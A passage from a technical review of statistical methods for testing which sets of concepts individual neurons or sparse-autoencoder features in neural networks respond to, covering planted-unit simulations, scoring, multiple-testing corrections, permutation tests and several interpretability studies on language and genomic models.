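Another measure is the correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, across inputs where at least one child is active. A negative correlation would be a sign of what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent's activation falls, but not to zero, as a child's rises. If the activation threshold is above zero, soft absorption can remove the child from the parent's set.

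They found that the features generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both kinds of absorption systematically make the hierarchies worse. This agrees with the results for text. But without a list of what each category should contain, they can't measure how much of a category a parent feature has lost.

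## Simulations with planted answers and controls for chance

Planted units let researchers measure how often a method reports the wrong set of concepts. The experimenter creates artificial units, chooses which concepts each one responds to, and gives the method only the activations. The experimenter can then count the concepts the method misses and those it wrongly reports.

### A test with eight concepts

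An inventory of eight concepts has 254 possible sets, excluding the empty set and the full set. If the experimenter drew sets at random, only 3 per cent would contain a single concept, while 28 per cent would contain four. It is better to plant the same number of units for each set size, for example 100 for each size from one to seven.

For a unit with the set A, the activation on a token of concept k could be

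a = s_k + e if k is in A, and a = e otherwise

where e is random noise and s_k is the strength of the unit's response to concept k. Varying the strengths shows how clear a response has to be before a method finds it. Some units should also respond more strongly to one of their concepts than to the others, as real neurons probably do.

The simulated concepts should differ in frequency, as real languages and topics do. Suppose concept a makes up 2 per cent of the tokens, and b and c make up 20 per cent each. A unit that fires on every token of these three concepts and on nothing else has an average precision of 0.48 for b and for c, but only 0.05 for a. If the three concepts were equally common, the unit's average precision would be 0.33 for each. A simulation with equal frequencies could therefore hide a method's tendency to miss rare concepts.

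The simulation also needs null units, whose activations are unrelated to the concepts. A method should report no set for these units. If it reports a set for 1 per cent of 10,000 null units, it produces 100 false positives. Even if it also finds all 700 planted units, one in eight of the units it reports is a false positive.

Another useful control is to plant general units that sometimes fail to fire and measure how often Wang and colleagues' rule mislabels them. The rule could easily classify them as "partial-shared" neurons, which are active in only some languages. For example, a general neuron with an independent 90 per cent chance of being active in each of ten languages will be active in all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The other 65 per cent of the time, the rule will label it partial-shared. Nobody knows how many of the partial-shared neurons in their study were general neurons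 mislabelled in this way.

### Scoring the reported set

Let A be the planted set and R the set that the method reports. An exact match scores 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. The other common scores give partial credit:

precision = |A ∩ R| / |R|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |A|

Jaccard = |A ∩ R| / |A ∪ R|

Precision is the share of reported concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of planted concepts that the method reports. The Jaccard score is the size of the intersection of the reported and planted sets divided by the size of their union. The table shows the scores for several answers when the planted set is {a, b, c}.

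| Reported set | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| {a, b, d} | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| {d, e, f, g, h} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last answer gets zero on every score, although it splits the concepts into the right two groups. DLN makes this error whenever it reports the smaller group and the unit responds to the larger one. Scoring the split separately from the set would distinguish this error from a completely wrong answer.

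Jaccard scores give partial credit, so a method can score well on large sets without telling concepts apart. A method that always answers "all eight concepts" scores 0.13 on single-concept units but 0.88 on units with seven concepts. Its average over sizes one to seven is 0.50, which could look respectable in a summary. Guessing three of the eight concepts at random for a three-concept unit scores 0.26 on average and is exactly right 2 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore report scores separately for each set size and compare them with random guessing.

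Planted answers can also expose problems that are hard to notice in real data. Suppose a unit's average activation is 3 on a, 2 on b, 1 on c and 0 on the other five concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every concept. Neighbouring levels overlap by 0.32, which is low enough to pass the threshold of 0.40 that DLN used in Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the concepts after a, after b or after c works equally well, so small random differences decide whether DLN reports {a}, {a, b} or {a, b, c}. If the planted set is {a, b, c} and the three answers are equally likely, DLN's precision is always 1, but its recall averages 0.67 and it finds the exact set only a third of the time.

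### More than a thousand false finds

Eight concepts can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. A researcher who tests every split on each of 10,000 null units runs 1.27 million tests. At a significance level of 0.001, about 1,270 of these will be false positives, more than the number of planted units. If the tests were independent, about 12 per cent of the null units would have at least one false positive. In practice the splits resemble one another, so the false positives cluster in fewer units.

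One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false finding across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a family-wise rate of 0.05, each of the 1.27 million tests needs a p-value below about 0.00000004. If the test statistic is roughly normal, it has to reach about 5.5 standard errors, compared with 3.3 for a p-value threshold of 0.001. Detecting a weak response half the time therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data. This is practical for language models because text is plentiful. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false.

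A low p-value still doesn't show that the set is right. Suppose a unit responds only to a, and the researcher compares the average activations of the two groups in each split. The group containing a always has the higher average, so with enough data all 127 splits will be significant. Each result correctly shows that the unit isn't null, but 126 of the splits give the wrong set.

### Shuffling the labels

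A permutation test estimates what chance alone would produce. The researcher computes a unit's score, shuffles the concept labels among the inputs, and computes the score again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001.

Each shuffle has to repeat any search in the original analysis. If a method reports the best of 127 splits, the researcher should also find the best of 127 splits in every shuffle. Comparing the real best split only with shuffled versions of that same split would recreate the problem described above and let up to about 12 per cent of null units pass at a threshold of 0.001.

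The researcher can also apply each shuffle to all the units at once and record the highest score in the whole model. A real score that exceeds this maximum in 95 per cent of the shuffles is significant at a family-wise error rate of 0.05. The scores must be on a common scale. A thousand shuffles are enough, however many units there are, whereas testing each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would take more than nine million shuffles per neuron.

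Similarity between neighbouring inputs is another danger. A French article about football contains hundreds of tokens on the same topic, in the same style. If a researcher shuffles the labels of individual tokens, the shuffled groups will all contain a similar mix of articles, and chance differences will look smaller than they are. Shuffling the labels of whole articles avoids this.

In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which aspects of an animal's behaviour a brain cell responds to. It uses calcium imaging, in which a cell glows when active and the glow fades over a second or two, so measurements taken close together are similar. They simulated 500 cells and 20 behavioural variables and linked each cell to exactly one variable, giving 500 true links among 10,000 possible pairs, or 5 per cent. They varied how strongly the cells responded and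 how often they failed to respond.

Standard tests that treat every measurement as independent found most of the true links, but on average only 6 to 13 per cent of the links they reported were true. Picking pairs at random would give 5 per cent. INTENSE instead compares each pair with versions made by shifting the behaviour record in time and wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps the slow changes in both signals but breaks the connection between them. When responses were strongest and most reliable, 99 per cent of the links it reported for continuous variables were true, and 92 per cent of those for two-state variables.

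INTENSE also shows how false positives increase when shuffles don't repeat a search. For each pair, it tries delays of up to two seconds and keeps the one with the strongest connection, but its shuffles don't repeat this step. Pospelov and colleagues measured the effect on three kinds of data with no true links. Between 3.4 and 6.4 pairs per thousand passed the p-value threshold of 0.001, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 when they fixed the delay at zero. Requiring a minimum strength as well as a low p-value reduced the rate to 0.6 per thousand or less.

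They don't correct for the number of tests by default, because the correction would depend on how many cells a recording contains. The same response could then pass in a small recording and fail in a large one. Neurons in small and large language models would have the same problem. A minimum response strength avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

### Choosing on one text and testing on another

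Using held-out data is a simpler way to reduce the number of tests. The researcher chooses the best split for each unit on one half of the text and tests only that split on the other half. For 10,000 null units, this requires 10,000 tests instead of 1.27 million and produces about ten false positives at a significance threshold of 0.001.

The researcher can also use the second half to test the set itself. If a unit's set is {a, b, c}, the unit should respond more strongly to each of these than to each of the other five concepts. The researcher can require all 15 comparisons to be significant at 0.001. No further correction is necessary for that unit, because if the claim is false, at least one comparison involves no real difference, and the chance that that comparison passes is at most 0.001. A graded unit can pass with more than one set, so the researcher should still report its whole response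 profile.

Testing on new text from the same source only guards against sampling error. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam generated prompts for 188 Python constructs, such as loops and built-in functions, and measured how strongly each neuron of a language model responded to each construct. A second set of prompts with the same mix of surrounding code gave almost the same responses. Changing the mix altered the responses more than twice as much as redrawing the prompts did. A set of concepts confirmed on new Wikipedia articles may therefore differ on novels or chat messages.

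### Planted cells that respond to two things

The supplementary INTENSE simulation is more relevant here than the main one, which can't test how well the method recovers sets because each cell responds to only one variable. The supplementary simulation has three variables: the animal's head direction, its speed, and whether an event is happening. A cell that responds to two of them is subset-responsive relative to this small set of variables. The table shows F1 scores for INTENSE and for the best of three versions of a regression model, a standard tool for this task.

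| What the cell responds to | INTENSE | Best regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Head direction | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Event | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Speed | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Head direction plus event | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Speed plus event | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Head direction plus speed | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Speed and event, only together | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Head direction and speed, only together | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In simulation, INTENSE detects responses to head direction and to the event perfectly when a cell responds to only one of them, but not when it responds to both. Each variable then accounts for only half of the cell's extra activity, so each response is weaker. If there are no false positives and the score pools all the cells, an F1 of 0.59 means that INTENSE detected about 42 per cent of the planted responses. A method can therefore be excellent on units that respond to one concept and still miss many of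 the concepts in a unit that responds to several.

Results are worse still in the last two rows, because the cell responds only when both variables are present, and INTENSE tests one at a time. A neuron can't require two languages at once, since a token has only one, but it could require overlapping concepts, such as a neuron that responds only to French verbs in the past tense. None of the methods detected a response in any of the 200 null cells. Pospelov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may favour INTENSE, because both come from the same software library.

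They also used planted cells to check a result from real mice. When variables such as running and speed occur together, a cell that responds to one can appear to respond to both. Accounting for these connections reduced the number of cells that seemed to respond to several variables from 1,480 to 868. Much of the reduction came from rules, fixed in advance, about which of two related variables should take priority.

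To test whether the remaining cells could also be mistakes, they added simulated cells that each responded to only one variable to the real records of behaviour. After the same corrections, INTENSE would still assign two or more variables to 4.5 per cent of the simulated cells, compared with 11.2 per cent of the real cells that responded to any variable. So some of the real cells probably respond to several variables, but misclassified single-variable cells could account for a good part of the 11.2 per cent.

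Researchers could run the same check for language models by planting single-language units among real text labels and counting how many a method assigns to two or more languages. DLN assigned 18 per cent of its selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to several languages, and the count would show how much of that figure to expect from errors.

### Testing groups of units from the top down

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) controls the family-wise error rate by testing groups of units before individual ones. Its method, CUTTIE, uses separate data for training the network, grouping the units and testing them. The grouping step arranges a layer's units in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, single units at the bottom, and strongly correlated units close together.

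CUTTIE tests the whole layer first, and moves down to smaller groups only while the larger group passes. For a family-wise error rate of 0.05, a group C in a layer of M units passes if

p × M / |C| ≤ 0.05

In a layer of 32 units, a group of eight needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, and a single unit needs one of at most 0.0016. The method therefore finds a broad region relatively easily but needs stronger evidence to identify smaller groups or single units within it.

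Each test checks whether a group of units contains information about differences between classes that the rest of the layer lacks, not what the units respond to. If two neurons respond identically to French and Spanish, each fails when tested alone because the other carries the same information, but the pair can pass when tested together.

One test of CUTTIE used simulated DNA sequences with 32 short patterns, or motifs, and a layer with one unit for each motif. Sixteen of the motifs affected the outcome, each for only one of four classes. The proportion of runs with a false positive stayed close to 0.05 in every version of the simulation. In the basic version, CUTTIE found nearly all the real effects with 2,000 or more sequences. A simpler method, which picked the units with the highest average scores, chose a wrong unit in almost every run, even though it was given the number of units to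 pick.

Testing each unit without considering the others also failed in nearly every run when irrelevant motifs tended to appear alongside relevant ones. But whether this is a failure depends partly on what counts as a mistake. A unit for one of these irrelevant motifs is more active for some classes than for others, because its motif tends to appear with a relevant one, so including that difference in a response profile would be correct.

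### Groups of classes in a genomic network

CUTTIE can also look for the classes that a unit distinguishes. It arranges the classes in a second tree by how similar their outcomes are, then repeats the tests for each group in the tree. With 12 classes, it tests 11 groups instead of all 2,047 ways to split the classes in two, but a set that cuts across these groups is never tested on its own.

The researchers applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts how accessible stretches of DNA are in 12 cell types from zebrafish embryos. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in the network's five layers. Most of the selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type. Units in layers two to four were often shared by cell types close together in the tree, such as the neural ones. The patterns the units detected also matched known binding sites for proteins active in the relevant cells, although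 the network was not given information about those sites.

This looks like the pattern that some studies found for related languages, but CUTTIE's tests don't establish that units are shared. If the tree groups French with Spanish, a unit that responds only to French passes the test for that group because it distinguishes the two languages, while a unit that responds equally to both fails. The evidence for sharing seems to come instead from scores for how much each unit contributes to the prediction for each cell type. The error control covers how the units are selected but not how these scores are described.

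The simulation also doesn't show whether CUTTIE can name the right set of classes for a unit. It has no units that respond to two or three classes, and the researchers tested only for differences among all four classes together. It does show that CUTTIE is good at finding informative units.

The INTENSE study concerns brain cells, and the CUTTIE study concerns a small genomic network. Neither includes a test on a language model, so the methods' error rates may not hold for a language model's neurons or SAE features.

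### Shared neurons for Python constructs

The best controls for chance overlap between units in a language model come from Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on code. For each of 169 constructs, Wilam listed the 5 per cent of the model's 147,456 neurons that responded most strongly. Two random lists of this length would share 5 per cent of their neurons on average. The lists for "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension, a compact way to build a list in code, shared about 26 per cent. Two lists for the loop, made from different sets of prompts, shared 87 per cent.

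The two uses of "for" share far more neurons than chance would produce, but the two sets are far from identical. Without the high agreement between repeated lists, we couldn't tell whether the other 74 per cent reflected a real difference or noise.

To find out what constructs with shared neurons have in common, Wilam then grouped them by the overlap of their lists and compared each category with 1,000 random reassignments of the category labels. The groups matched the kinds of built-in names in Python, such as exceptions, warnings, functions and types. Of the grammatical categories, only the four kinds of comprehension passed the test, with a p-value of 0.004. The others, including compound statements and the distinction between statements and expressions, failed. Some grammatical constructs also shared neurons with built-in names. For example, the "del" statement and the "delattr" function,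 which both delete things, had 20 per cent of their neurons in common.

Wilam concludes that shared neurons follow the category of a construct and not its grammar. The link to category is well supported, but the lack of a link to grammar is less certain. Of the 169 constructs, 143 are built-in names and only 26 are elements of the grammar, so there was much less data for finding grammatical groups. The names in a category may also share neurons because programmers use them in similar places. Exceptions, for instance, usually follow "raise" or "except".

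The lists don't show which set of constructs each neuron responds to. Each list contains exactly 5 per cent of the neurons, so the average neuron is on 8.5 of the 169 lists whatever the neurons respond to. If the lists were random, most neurons would be on between 3 and 14. Being on eight lists is therefore unremarkable, and only an unusually high number of lists, or an unusual combination of related constructs, would be evidence that a neuron responds to a real set.

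Wilam also compared removing each list of neurons with removing random lists of the same length. The test covered 16 constructs whose grammar fixes what comes next. For 14 of them, removing the construct's own neurons raised the model's prediction error more than removing random ones did on average. But the increase was larger than that from each of 320 random lists for only eight constructs. Removing 7,373 neurons can do considerable damage by chance, so a single random control is not enough.

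### A construct or its keyword

A unit can also appear to respond to a concept when it responds only to a word that accompanies the concept. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) examined this in a small eight-layer Python model in which most components are inactive on any given input. The study looked at each feed-forward block's outputs, not the intermediate neurons that most of this reference discusses. For each construct, it kept the units that were active on most prompts, regardless of which built-in name appeared with the construct.

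It then tested the same units on "checker" prompts, in which the keyword appears without the construct. For example, "break" appeared in a comment, in quoted text or as part of a variable name. The table shows the results at the strictest setting for layer five, where the effect was strongest.

| Kind of construct | Units found | Not active on the keyword alone |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple statements, such as "import" and "break" | 16 | 10 |
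| Eighteen other statements, such as "for" and "if" | 55 | 32 |
| Thirty-four built-in names, such as "print" | 36 | 0 |

More than half of the units for statements seem to respond to the construct itself, while those for built-in names respond to the word. But there are fewer than three units per construct on average, and the results depend on the threshold. At a much lower threshold, the share of construct-only units in layer five fell to 30 per cent for the simple statements and 9 per cent for the others.

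The study calls a unit "shared" if it responds to both a construct and its keyword, so these figures don't measure how many units respond to several constructs. They do suggest a useful control. Before concluding that a unit responds to a group of languages, a researcher could check whether it responds to one language's words in text in another language.

*CSP-Atlas* also reports that the six simple statements share a cluster because none of them contains a nested block of code. That is a grammatical property, so the finding appears to conflict with the results for OpenCoder. But the six formed a single cluster in layer three and were spread over at least two in later layers, and the study didn't compare the clusters with shuffled labels. A shuffle test would have to account for the choice of both layer and cluster. Until someone runs one, the OpenCoder result is more reliable, although the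 models are different enough that both results could be right.

### The missing test for language models

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no study that plants subset-responsive units in a language model and checks whether a method recovers the set of concepts each unit responds to. The closest match was *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate a concept, such as animals, in a model's activations from only some of its instances. It tests whether a method finds the region that represents a concept, not whether it finds all the concepts that activate a unit. The synthetic clusters used to study sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, are closer to a test with planted units but don't come from a language model.

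Such a test would be fairly easy to build from real activations. Researchers could take a neuron's activations, reassign them at random among articles so that they no longer depend on language, and then add a fixed amount on every Chinese and Japanese token. The simulated neuron would keep much of a real neuron's irregular behaviour, but the set of languages it responds to would be known. Researchers could then apply DLN, a rule based on activation rates and a search over formulas to the same simulated neurons, and compare how often each method recovers the exact set.

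Units made this way have no effect on the model's output, so they can't be used to check an ablation. To check one, the experimenter would have to plant a unit in the model itself, for example by training a small model in which a chosen neuron can be active only on two languages.
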